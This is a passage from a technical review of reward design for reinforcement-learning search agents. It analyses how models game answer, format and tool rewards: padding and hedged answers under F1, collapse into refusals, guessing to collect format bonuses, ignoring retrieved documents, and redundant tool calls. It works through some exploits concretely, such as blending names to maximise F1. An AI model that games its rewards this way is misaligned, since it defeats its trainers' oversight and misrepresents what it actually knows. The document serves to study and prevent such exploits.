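Unlike EM and CEM, F1 falls gradually as the answer gets longer. With a two-word reference, an answer of L words that contains the reference scores 4/(L + 2), so the 30-word sentence scores 4/32 and the five-word hedge scores 4/7.

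F1 therefore discourages padding, but it can still reward hedging. Suppose the model has narrowed the answer down to Madison and Adams and has no reason to prefer either. If it picks one at random, it scores 0.5 on average under both EM and F1. If it writes both names, it scores 0 under EM but 0.57 under F1, whichever name is right. With only these two candidates, picking one gives a higher expected F1 than writing both only if that name has more than a 4/7 chance of being right.

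Without the "or", the hedge scores 0.67. More generally, a bare list of n two-word names scores 2/(n + 1) if one of them is right and the names share no words. Picking one of n equally likely names at random scores 1/n on average. The list scores higher whenever n is greater than 1. With ten names, for example, it scores 0.18, while a random pick averages 0.10.

The result changes when the candidate names share a word. If the candidates are James Madison and James Monroe, picking one at random scores 0.75 on average, because the wrong name still scores 0.5. "James Madison or James Monroe" scores only 0.57. The highest-scoring answer is "James Madison Monroe", which is neither man's name but scores 0.8 whichever man is correct.

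These are calculations, and a model will learn such tricks only if it happens to produce them during training. Padding is easier to produce by chance, and two teams report seeing it.

### Padding in R1-Searcher and ZEROSEARCH

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with each of the three scores as the answer reward. They used the F1 score itself as the reward, while for EM and CEM the reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first four columns of scores below are CEM, in percent.

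| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average CEM | Average EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 36.3 |
| CEM | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 50.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 53.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that F1 is the best reward of the three and suggest that EM is too strict for open-ended questions. The difference between F1 and CEM is small, and CEM did better on Bamboogle. The EM result looks more like a failed training run than the usual effect of a strict reward. On HotpotQA, the EM-trained model was only 3.4 points behind the F1-trained one. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0%, below the untrained Llama model's 32.6% without search, even though its training data included questions from that set.

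The runs may also have differed in how they weighed format against correctness. If the format penalty of −2 still applied, a right answer in a bad format scored −1 in the EM and CEM runs, the same as a wrong answer in a good format. With F1, the well-formatted wrong answer would have scored one point higher than the badly formatted right one.

Song and colleagues saw padding when they trained on CEM, but these results limit how much the final model can have padded its answers. A model that answered every question with a 30-word sentence would score close to 0 on EM, but the final model averaged 50.5%. Its CEM was 9.0 points higher than its EM, compared with 7.6 points for the F1-trained model. It may have padded only some answers, or the short-answer rule may already have been in force during this run.

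Under the CEM reward, a padded right answer that breaks this rule scores −1 instead of 1, the same as a short wrong answer, so the model no longer gains by padding. Under F1, the rule makes less difference because the 30-word sentence already earns only 0.125, and short hedges can still satisfy the rule.

Sun and colleagues also saw padding, but they attribute it to a different score, exact match. When they used it as the reward in preliminary experiments for ZEROSEARCH, the model wrote excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1.

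The explanation doesn't fit exact match as Sun and colleagues define it for their evaluation, because the normalised prediction must equal a reference answer, so a long answer that includes the right name gets no reward. The explanation would fit a reward that tests for inclusion, as CEM does. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the reward in their preliminary runs used the same test as the evaluation. If it did, the long answers need another explanation. The model may have been rewarded so rarely that training didn't push it towards either longer or shorter answers.

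### When F1 did worse than exact match

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* reports the opposite ranking from R1-Searcher. It rebuilds Search-R1 with the same kind of data and retriever. The reward comparison uses Qwen2.5 models with 3B and 7B parameters, trained using PPO and a prompt that asks for searches and answers directly, without think blocks. F1+ is the paper's own reward, explained below. The scores are averages over seven question sets.

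| Reward | 7B, scored by EM | 7B, scored by F1 | 3B, scored by EM | 3B, scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on F1 produced longer answers, averaging 2.85 in length over the first 250 steps, compared with 2.42 for EM. Nine out of ten answers had a length of at most 4 with F1 and at most 3 with EM. This is expected from the formulas, since one extra word lowers the F1 reward for a two-word answer by a fifth and removes the EM reward entirely.

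The paper attributes part of the lower accuracy to this length bias, but a difference of half a word can't explain much. If long answers were the main problem, the F1-trained models should have done well when scored by F1, but they did worse on F1 too.

A larger problem was that F1-trained models of both sizes increasingly left questions unanswered, which the paper calls *answer avoidance*. The overall score dropped sharply during training as the share of questions answered fell, but accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable.

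### Why a model stops answering

A missing answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one. According to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, this lets the policy slide into the simpler behaviour of not answering. The policy gradient supports only part of this account. Let a be the probability that the model gives an answer and e the average score of the answers it gives. The average reward is a·e, and the push on a is proportional to

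a · (1 − a) · e

This is never negative, so on average the reward doesn't push the model towards silence. But on a question where the model is nearly always wrong, e is close to 0, so the reward barely pushes it towards answering either. Something else, possibly PPO's critic, can then start a slide into silence. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 and the answer is wrong, the update makes everything in that rollout less likely, including the opening answer tag. Once a is small, the factor a·(1 − a) makes recovery slow, just as it does for a model that has stopped searching.

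EM also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, so that doesn't explain why the F1 runs collapsed and the EM runs with the same prompt didn't. EM doesn't always prevent collapse, either. In the paper's EM training with a prompt that required think blocks, the think tags multiplied, and late in the collapse the model wrote refusals such as "I cannot answer".

The equal zeros for wrong and missing answers may help explain why F1 worked so much better in R1-Searcher. There, a rollout with no answer block breaks the format rules and scores −2, two points less than a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues also trained on F1 without any format reward and mention no such collapse, but their default algorithm was REINFORCE, which has no critic.

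### The F1+ reward

F1+ adds two small penalties to the F1 score:

R = F1 − 0.1 · [no search] − 0.1 · [no answer]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches and answers wrongly earns 0, one that searches and never answers earns −0.1, and one that does neither earns −0.2. The push on the model's decision to answer becomes a·(1 − a)·(e + 0.1), which now stays positive even on questions the model always gets wrong.

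The penalty for not searching applies to correct answers too. A model that correctly answers "James Madison" from memory gets a reward of 0.9, so searching gives a higher expected reward unless it lowers the expected F1 by 0.1 or more. This is a much weaker incentive to search than the search reward in R1-Searcher's first stage.

With F1+, the answer rate no longer collapsed. The 7B model's average exact match rose from 0.391 to 0.429, and the 3B model's rose from 0.288 to 0.321. The 3B model did better with F1+ than with EM training on all seven question sets. The 7B model did better on five but worse on PopQA and Bamboogle, and its average was only 0.7 points higher.

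F1+'s advantage over EM nearly disappears when the model is trained with REINFORCE. The paper's final system, Search-R1++, combines F1+ with REINFORCE and scores 0.442 at 7B and 0.331 at 3B. With the same prompt and algorithm but plain EM as the reward, the scores are 0.437 and 0.328. F1+ clearly fixes the F1 reward in these experiments, but the evidence that it beats EM comes mostly from the 3B model trained with PPO.

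The two penalties were also introduced together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Only the penalty for a missing answer addresses avoidance directly. It works much like ReSearch's floor, since both score a wrong answer 0.1 higher than a missing one. That floor barely changed accuracy for Jayadas and colleagues, but their plain F1 runs hadn't collapsed, so there was less to fix.

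If the software counts any text between answer tags as an answer, a model can avoid the F1+ penalty by writing "I cannot answer" there. That response still earns nothing for accuracy, but F1+ then gives the model no more reason to attempt the question than plain F1 does.

### Rewards that encourage guessing

A model that has searched and found nothing useful should sometimes say so, but none of the rewards discussed so far encourages this. Under EM, admitting ignorance earns 0 and a guess has a small chance of earning 1, so guessing is always at least as good. Not answering is an even worse choice under F1+.

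Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Answer or to Abstain* that answer-only rewards teach search agents to fabricate answers when retrieval fails. Their prompt explicitly allows the model to answer "not enough information". After ordinary training, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, their models used this option on fewer than 2% of questions, although they got more than 40% wrong.

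Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the version trained by ReSearch to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. The original model did so on 18.75% of questions and the trained one on 3.65%. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25% with training, but precision, the share of given answers that were right, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%. The comparison used just 80 questions, so the drop in refusals is more convincing than the small change in precision.

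### Why a reward for refusing gets out of hand

One possible remedy is to reward honest refusals. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GRPO. They gave "I don't know" a reward of 0.5, but only when no rollout in the group had answered the question correctly, to try to limit the bonus to questions beyond the model's ability. The model learned to refuse difficult questions instead of working on them, and its accuracy improved more slowly than with the ordinary reward.

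The restriction fails because refusals make it easier to satisfy, so the more often the model refuses, the more often refusing earns a reward. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts. A group of eight real attempts contains no right answer 17% of the time. If four of the eight rollouts refuse, only four attempts remain, and the chance that none succeeds is 41%. If six refuse, it is 64%.

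Zhang and colleagues found that a much smaller reward for refusing can make a model refuse almost every question. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a fixed reward for each refusal. With a reward of 0.05, the trained model refused 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly. Without that reward, accuracy was 49.3%.

A refusal worth 0.05 has a higher expected reward than an attempt only when the model's chance of being right is below 5%. GRPO's normalisation, which cancels the size of a bonus, probably explains the collapse. If one of 16 rollouts refuses and the other 15 are wrong, the refusal gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as if it had been the only right answer. When the group also contains a right answer, a refusal worth 0.05 falls below the group's average, so training discourages it. An untrained search agent produces many groups without a right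 answer, and once it learns to refuse, it stops making the attempts that could have produced one.

The effect of a refusal reward depends heavily on how the model was trained beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, even a refusal reward of 0.2 didn't cause a collapse. The model refused 23.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

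Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data also had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the unprepared model refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the prepared model refused 1.8%.

### BAPO: refusing only after learning to answer

Liu and colleagues keep the reward of 0.5 and the condition that no response in the group has the right answer, but they control when the bonus applies.

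Early in training, the bonus for answering "I don't know" is off unless refusals fall below 5% of responses. This lets the model learn how to search while keeping refusals from disappearing altogether. The bonus turns on once the validation score has stopped improving for several steps. From then on, the software also resamples groups of responses with no right answer up to twice, to give the model more chances to produce a right answer or a refusal.

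Even in this later stage, the bonus is off for questions where the rollouts disagree widely, which means at least four different answers in a group of eight. Liu and colleagues treat such variety as a sign that the model is still exploring. It could equally mean that the model is guessing, in which case a refusal would be especially appropriate. The bonus applies instead to questions on which the model has settled on one or a few wrong answers.

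The bonus applies only if every rollout in the group has a correctness score of 0 or less. This is stricter than it sounds because the score is F1, which gives partial credit. If F1 compares words, a single answer of "James Monroe" scores 0.5 on the Citibank question and cancels the bonus for the whole group. Liu and colleagues describe their F1 as character-level, but nearly any two names share a letter, so the bonus would then hardly ever apply. They show it being given regularly, so their code presumably uses some other test.

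With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BAPO averaged 50.5% accuracy on four multi-hop sets, compared with 51.7% for the same training without the refusal reward. The refusal reward raised precision from 51.7% to 57.8%. Calculating from the accuracy and precision on each set, the model trained without that reward gave about 52 right and 48 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the BAPO model gave about 51 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 14 refusals (the figures are rounded). BAPO therefore gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. It refused most often on Musique, the hardest of the four sets.

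The timing of the bonus accounts for much of this. The table shows versions of the 3B model, averaged over the same four sets.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Bonus also applies when answers vary widely | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Bonus applies throughout training | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed bonus for any refusal | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

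The model in the last row has the highest precision, but it achieves this by refusing more than half of the questions, so precision alone is as easy to game as any other single score.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model refused the right questions. They gave the model trained without a refusal reward five attempts at each refused question, and it failed on about 75% to 77% of these questions, depending on model size. So roughly a quarter of the refusals were on questions the model could answer after ordinary training, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

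### AWA-RL: a different price for each question

Zhang and colleagues set the refusal reward separately for each question. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), first runs a model trained without a refusal option on every training question and records its success rate p, which they raise to 0.05 if it is lower. The base reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time pays 0.80 for a refusal. With γ at 0.2, it pays only 0.28. Lower values of γ thus push the model to keep trying.

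The paper justifies this by treating p^γ as the expected reward for answering and comparing it with the reward for refusing. But a right answer earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward for answering is the model's actual success rate. If γ is 0.2 and the success rate stays at p, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.245. The base reward therefore still favours refusing on hard questions, which the method presumably needs in order to produce any refusals.

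A second mechanism guards against collapse. From the success rates, the software computes how many refusals to expect in a batch. If the model refuses more often than that, the reward for refusing falls, to as low as −1. Suppose the expected refusal rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, which is halfway from 30% to 100%. The refusal reward then moves halfway from its base value towards −1, so a reward of 0.28 becomes −0.36. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises towards 1 in the same way. The software smooths these changes over several steps so that one unusual batch doesn't change the reward sharply.

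This breaks the feedback loop behind the earlier collapses, because the penalty for refusing grows as refusals become more common. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique. "Prepared" means the model first learned from the 5,000 worked examples.

| Model | Reward for refusing | Accuracy | Precision | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | none | 0.493 | 0.500 | 1.7% |
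| Unprepared | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 99.9% |
| Unprepared | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.459 | 0.591 | 24.6% |
| Prepared | none | 0.552 | 0.559 | 1.2% |
| Prepared | 0.20 | 0.488 | 0.649 | 23.9% |
| Prepared | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.662 | 19.2% |

For the prepared model, AWA-RL cut wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by about two. It beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on accuracy and precision. But the paper reports no fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 for the prepared model, and a value of 0.1 might have come closer to AWA-RL's results. AWA-RL's advantage is much clearer for the unprepared model, because every fixed reward in the comparison made that model refuse nearly every question.

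### Answers longer than a phrase

Padding is harder to penalise when the task calls for a paragraph or a report, because the answer is supposed to be long. Exact match is useless for such answers. F1 still gives a score, but it ignores word order, and adding a "not" barely lowers the score. If the reference is "Madison was president", the answer "Madison was not president" has an F1 of 0.86.

A language model can judge meaning instead, but it needs instructions on how to treat extra content. Zhang and colleagues' judge for short answers must decide whether the prediction means the same as one of the reference answers. That part of its instructions has no rule about length, so whether a padded or hedged answer passes depends on how the judge interprets "the same".

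The same authors ran into a form of padding in their citations. Their model must list the documents that support its answer, and a language model scores how much of the necessary evidence the list covers. On its own, this coverage score has the same weakness as CEM. With five documents per search, a model that searches twice can cite all ten and be sure of including everything useful that it found. To prevent this, the judge also gives a redundancy score of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations, and training subtracts it:

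A = 2 · answer + 3 · coverage − 1 · redundancy

Each of the three scores is first normalised within the group of rollouts, and A is the resulting advantage. "Answer" includes the reward for refusing.

The weights still leave some room for padding, because an extra standard deviation of coverage offsets three of redundancy. A model that isn't sure which of its ten documents matter may therefore score highest by citing several it doesn't need, much as F1 can reward it for naming two presidents.

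## How models exploit the format reward itself

A model can also earn reward for the structure of its output when the answer inside is worthless. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 106 billion parameters at Amazon to research questions on the open web. The model could search, read pages and run Python code, with up to 100 tool calls per question, and it had to put its final answer in a box, as in ReSearch. The reward included a bonus for producing a boxed answer, but the model learned to collect it by guessing without using any tools, so the researchers removed the bonus.

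They don't report the size of the bonus or how many rollouts turned into guesses.

### When guessing pays better than searching

An invented example shows how guessing can win even when searching gives better answers. Suppose that on some hard questions, the model is right 10% of the time when it searches, but only half of its searching rollouts end in a valid boxed answer. The others use up their budget first. When the model guesses, it is right only 2% of the time, but the box is always valid. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.2 for a valid box, the average rewards are:

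- searching: 0.10 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.20
- guessing: 0.02 + 1 · 0.2 = 0.22

Training on this reward favours guessing. Without the bonus, searching earns 0.10 and guessing 0.02, so training favours searching.

More generally, let s and m be the success rates of searching and guessing, and let v_s and v_m be the shares of their rollouts that end in a valid box. If guesses are valid more often than searches, guessing earns more whenever the bonus b satisfies

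b > (s − m) / (v_m − v_s)

In the example, the threshold is 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16. If 80% of the searching rollouts ended in a valid box, the threshold would rise to 0.40, and a bonus of 0.2 would be safe. But a model that has already switched to guessing gets little practice at finishing a search, so it may never reach 80%.

GRPO can strengthen the effect. In a group of eight searches and eight guesses, all 16 answers are wrong about 37% of the time, and the rewards then differ only by the format bonus. If four of the searches run out of budget and miss the bonus, each of them gets an advantage of −1.73, while every guess gets +0.58.

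Chang and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because their answer scores are noisy. A rollout that scores 0.1 above 15 otherwise equal rollouts then gets an advantage of about 0.09, and one that scores 1 above them gets about 0.94. With the division, both would get the same advantage. When only this setting differed, the version without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7). Removing the division keeps the advantage from a small bonus small, but it wouldn't fix the example, where guessing has the higher average reward.

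### What replaced the bonus

The new reward has no positive part that a rollout can earn regardless of its answer:

- A language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, but only if the rollout commits to an explicit answer.
- A rollout needs at least two successful tool calls to earn a positive reward.
- Malformed tool calls reduce the reward in proportion to their share of all calls, down to half in the worst case.
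- A rollout that exhausts its budget without an answer gets −0.1.

A guess without tools now earns 0 even if it is right. In the example, searching earns 0.10 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 on average, which is more than guessing earns.

The penalty of −0.1 could still make guessing attractive on questions where searching almost never works, but the choice of training questions guards against this. Chang and colleagues first dropped every question that the model answered correctly without tools in any of eight attempts, about a quarter of the set. They then kept questions that it answered correctly in one to three of eight attempts with tools. Even if only one attempt in eight succeeded and the other seven ran out of budget, the average reward would be 0.125 − 0.0875 = 0.0375, which is still positive.

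The two-call requirement covers rollouts that make no tool calls, which the penalty for malformed calls would miss. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to answer scientific questions about images, had no such requirement. Its first reward gave a perfect tool score to rollouts that used no tools, and the policy ended up never using one. Answering directly was also more reliable early in training, because each tool call added a step that could fail. The revised reward gives a full bonus for using at least one tool, and the policy kept using tools. But a pointless call also earns the bonus, as it did in R1-Searcher's first stage. In Rufus-Air, tool calls earn no reward and only make the answer eligible for one.

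An agent might be able to shrink the reduction for malformed calls by adding valid ones, because the reduction depends on the malformed share of all calls. If the reduction is linear, an agent with two malformed calls out of four keeps 75% of its reward, but it would keep 90% if it added six trivial but valid Python calls. Chang and colleagues don't report seeing this.

### A bonus, a penalty and a multiplier

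The table applies several rewards to the same example. It assumes that every right answer is in a valid box and that every invalid rollout runs out of budget without an answer.

| Reward | Searching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Answer, plus 0.2 if valid | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Answer, minus 0.2 if invalid | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Answer, halved if invalid | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rufus-Air's new reward | 0.05 | 0.00 |

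Turning the bonus into a penalty of the same size doesn't help. Guessing comes out 0.02 ahead under both rewards, because a bonus of 0.2 for valid rollouts is the same as giving every rollout 0.2 and taking it back from the invalid ones. The baseline cancels the 0.2 that every rollout receives. So Rufus-Air's reward works because its penalty is small and guesses can't earn anything, not simply because it replaced a bonus with a penalty.

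A format multiplier, by contrast, can reduce the reward for a right answer, but a wrong answer scores 0 in any format, so a model can't gain reward from format alone. The drawback is that a model that never answers correctly learns nothing about format from the multiplier, so it misses the early guidance that seemed to help the small base models in the *Empirical Study*.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies a bonus for search effort by the reward for the answer, so a rollout whose answer earns nothing gets nothing for its searches. A correct answer earns up to 0.9, and the bonus grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. The model can therefore still gain by padding a successful rollout with needless searches.

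The choice between a bonus and a penalty matters more when the software scores each step separately, because a model can collect more bonuses by adding steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents for software engineering and terminal tasks instead of search, avoids this with a penalty-only rule. Part of its reward depends on whether a language model judges each stage of the task complete, and an agent could mislead this judge by repeatedly running the same test command.

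To discourage this, a program gives each step a tool-call score of −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The rules forbid commands that do nothing, scripts that only print fixed text, repeated commands, and steps, other than the last, that contain reasoning but no action. A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of at most −1, even in a successful rollout where it would otherwise have earned 1.5. The rules don't change the reward for steps in a failed stage of a failed rollout, which is already −1.2.

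After 30 training steps, the agent solved 49.4% of the test problems when trained without the tool-call score and 56.0% when trained with it. The agent trained without the score also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the agent trained with the full reward almost never repeated them. These are single runs, but the change in behaviour closely matches what the rules penalise.

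### Think tags that multiply

Models can also overproduce required tags when there is no format reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with PPO, using exact match as the only reward and a prompt that required a think block after every new piece of information. In both models, the number of think tags surged as performance collapsed.

The paper's sample rollouts show the change. Shortly before the collapse, a model was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs. Before searching, it wrote "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007", each in its own think block. After the search, it wrote one block containing "2017" and an empty one, then answered correctly. After the collapse, the model ran one useful search for a question about the first Curious George book. It then wrote "1941" in block after block, some nested inside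 others, and the printed part of the rollout contains no answer.

The paper suggests that the model had learned to increase its reward by writing more think tags. Before the collapse, the correlation between a rollout's number of think tags and its reward was 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. This period was the last ten steps according to the main text, but the last 100 according to the appendix.

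Ten steps contain about 5,000 rollouts, which is plenty for measuring a correlation. But the rollouts all come from a short stretch of one training run, when the policy had little time to change, so they can't show whether tags generally rise with reward before a collapse. They are also weak evidence that the tags caused the reward, for two further reasons.

Exact match scores only the final answer, so an extra tag can raise the score only by helping the model search or answer. The correlation between think blocks and success could instead arise because successful rollouts complete more steps. A rollout that reads two sets of documents and finishes needs at least three think blocks, while one that breaks off early may have only one.

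Second, PPO sampled one rollout per question in these experiments, so the correlation compares rollouts on different questions. If some questions are both easier and more likely to elicit extra tags, the correlation will be positive even if the tags have no effect. In the trained Search-R1 model, the paper found the opposite pattern, with longer reasoning associated with lower accuracy, though it acknowledges that other factors may contribute.

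A better test would cut off saved rollouts just before a redundant think block, then have the model continue many times with the block and many times without it. If the block made a right answer more likely, training would tend to reinforce it. If it didn't, the growth in tags would look more like a side effect of unstable training.

A format reward might have slowed this growth. The checker from the *Empirical Study* rejects two think blocks in a row, so the model would have lost its format bonus at the first redundant block. Further blocks would have brought no extra penalty, because the checker only passes or fails the whole rollout. Fan and colleagues report that their models' responses grew drastically longer without a format reward, and they credit the reward with stabilising training.

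*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* removed think blocks from the prompt. Its "fast thinking" template tells the model to search if it needs outside knowledge and to use the results directly to answer. Training was more stable, and average exact match rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7B model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3B model.

The evidence for better stability is stronger than for better accuracy. Each model improved on five of the seven question sets and got worse on two, and the gains of 1.9 and 0.8 points are smaller than the differences between seeds that Jayadas and colleagues saw in their small model. Jin and colleagues reported 0.431 for a 7B model trained with think blocks, more than the new template achieved. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* couldn't fully reproduce the original Search-R1 scores, so its comparison uses a lower baseline. The new template also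 discourages any written reasoning, so the results don't show whether the tags themselves caused the trouble.

### Unreadable reasoning that still earns reward

Removing or penalising surplus tags doesn't constrain the text between them. Song and colleagues added their rule against unreadable text after a base model trained without a KL penalty produced nonsense. They report that their format rewards made training more stable, but they don't isolate the effect of this rule.

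A small KL penalty is another possible safeguard. Chang and colleagues measured its effect on *entropy*, which is low when the model strongly favours a few next tokens and high when it spreads its probability over many. Without the penalty, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 during training. With a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, it rose only to 0.94, and accuracy on held-out questions also rose. High entropy makes unusual tokens more likely, and one odd token can lead the model further from normal text, though the output isn't necessarily nonsense.

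In the unreviewed experiments from May 2026, one run with a format reward produced unreadable reasoning. A 3B instruct model, trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, was asked whether *Jewish Currents* or *Card Player* is a progressive quarterly magazine. Its think block began in ordinary English, then turned into a mixture of many writing systems and fragments of code. The model then answered "Jewish Currents" and got the reward. It also correctly named Jared Kushner's father-in-law after similar gibberish.

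In that run, 88 responses had a correct answer and more than 30 non-Latin characters. A matching run on Natural Questions had several hundred more. These counts show that the problem happened repeatedly, but without the total number of responses, they don't show how common it was.

The model could still answer correctly because some questions offered only two choices, some answers were well known, and others appeared in the search results. The checker from the *Empirical Study* accepts any text inside a think block, so it would reject only rollouts where the model also made several invalid attempts before answering. With λ_f at 0.2, a correct answer in a rejected rollout would still receive a reward of 0.8.

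The gibberish could persist without increasing the reward, because the update reinforces all the text the model wrote in a successful rollout. If readable and unreadable rollouts succeed equally often, the reward favours neither. Rufus-Air's boxed guesses were different because the unwanted behaviour itself was rewarded with a bonus.

### Telling exploitation from instability

The total reward can hide both problems. If the model in the guessing example switched entirely from searching to guessing, its average reward would rise from 0.20 to 0.22 while its accuracy fell from 10% to 2%. Logging the answer and format rewards separately would show the drop in accuracy and help detect the overfitting that Jin and colleagues suspected at large values of λ_f.

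The table gives the patterns one would expect in typical cases. It comes from the mechanisms above and not from a measured comparison.

| What to log | Guessing to collect a format bonus | Unstable training |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | rises | falls, sometimes late |
| Answer reward | falls or stops improving | falls, sometimes late |
| Share of well-formed rollouts | rises | falls, unless the damage stays inside the blocks |
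| Successful tool calls | fall because the model guesses | fall because its output breaks down |
| Text of the rollouts | tidy, with little research | repetitive or unreadable |
| Entropy | probably falls as the model settles on guessing | may drift upwards or change suddenly |

Even the answer reward may fall only after the reasoning has become unreadable. In the May 2026 experiments, many runs reached their best score within 50 to 200 steps and later collapsed, but the reasoning had often broken down before the score fell much. Researchers can catch this earlier by reading a random sample of rollouts, including successful ones, and by tracking repeated phrases, unexpected alphabets and the number of invalid actions. After the collapse, the extracted answer in the logs was often "and". This probably came from the software's own "rethink" sentence, which names the opening and closing answer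 tags with "and" between them.

A fall in tool calls also needs to be checked against individual rollouts, because it can mean that the model is going back to guessing. Calls per question fell early in Rufus-Air's 40 training steps, but the rollouts showed that the model had not done this. Successful rollouts had become about four calls shorter and unsuccessful ones about seven, while accuracy on held-out questions kept rising. Later, the number of rollouts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of these that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%.

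When the cause is unclear from the logs, researchers can restart training from a checkpoint taken just before the problem appeared, running several seeds with the format bonus and several without it. If the guesses appear only with the bonus, the model is probably exploiting it. If the output breaks down either way, the bonus is unlikely to be the main cause, and it would be better to try a stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate next.

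## Searches that are made but not used

A model can run real searches in the correct format, retrieve useful documents and still answer from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking* and defines it as a form of reward hacking in which the policy satisfies the format and answer rewards, but its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return.

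In a simple case, the Citibank rollout ran both searches but would have answered "James Madison" whatever they returned. The structural checker accepts this rollout, and a reward just for searching would raise its score. This behavior does harm when the model's memory is wrong, because the model ignores documents that could have corrected the mistake, and the finished text still looks as if it rests on sources.

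### Two signs of an unused search

Ma and colleagues look for two signs of this behaviour. One is that the model comes to use only a few tools, or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. The other is that its reasoning and answer stay the same when the returned documents are changed in meaningful ways.

It is harder to tell when a model has ignored a search result than when it has ignored the output of code. A program's output is often the answer itself, so a wrong value or an error message is easy to see, and comparing the output with the model's answer exposes a model that ignored it. With a retrieved passage, the model still has to reason its way to an answer, and a correct answer looks the same whether it came from the passage or from memory.

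To look for the collapse, the researchers retrained DeepResearcher with a knowledge-graph tool in addition to its web search and page reader. This version, DeepResearcher+, kept the usual format and answer rewards. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page reader. Normalised entropy turns such shares into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the model uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. If the remaining 2.2% of calls went to the knowledge graph, H for DeepResearcher+ is about 0.22. During training, H fell for DeepResearcher, while the Proof-of-Use model settled at a middle value.

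This is only indirect evidence of hacking, because H doesn't measure whether a model uses what its tools return. H is 1 for a model that picks tools at random and ignores all their results, and 0 for a model that reads every search result closely and needs no other tool. Web search returns a snippet of each page, which may be enough to answer a short factual question.

The evidence that answers stay the same when search results change is more direct, but there is less of it. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as though the tool had returned the information. The Proof-of-Use model marked the response as unhelpful and output a plan to try another tool. Ma and colleagues print one example and write that the pattern is consistent, but they don't give a rate.

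### How Proof-of-Use scores a rollout

Proof-of-Use makes the model declare which documents it is using, and then tests the declaration.

1. The software gives every returned document an ID.
2. After each tool response, the model must open its think block with a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether the response helped. With a "yes" it must cite the IDs of the helpful documents, and with a "no" it must cite nothing.
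3. A program gives each of these steps +1 if the tags are correct, the citations agree with the verdict and the cited IDs exist. Otherwise the step gets −1. The average over the steps is the citation reward.
4. The software picks one step with valid citations at random, changes the documents there and measures how the probability of a "yes" moves.
5. A judge model scores how well the cited documents support the final answer, from 0 to 1. A judge also scores whether the answer is correct.

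The swap in step 4 depends on the verdict. If the verdict is "yes", the software replaces the cited documents with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is q − q′, where q is the probability of "yes" before the swap and q′ is the probability after it. For example, if replacing the Citibank page lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7, but if the probability stays at 0.9, the reward is zero. If the verdict is "no", the software replaces one randomly chosen document with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward is q′ − q.

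The answer part is a mixture of the two judge scores:

answer part = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness, with α = σ(κ(τ − c̄))

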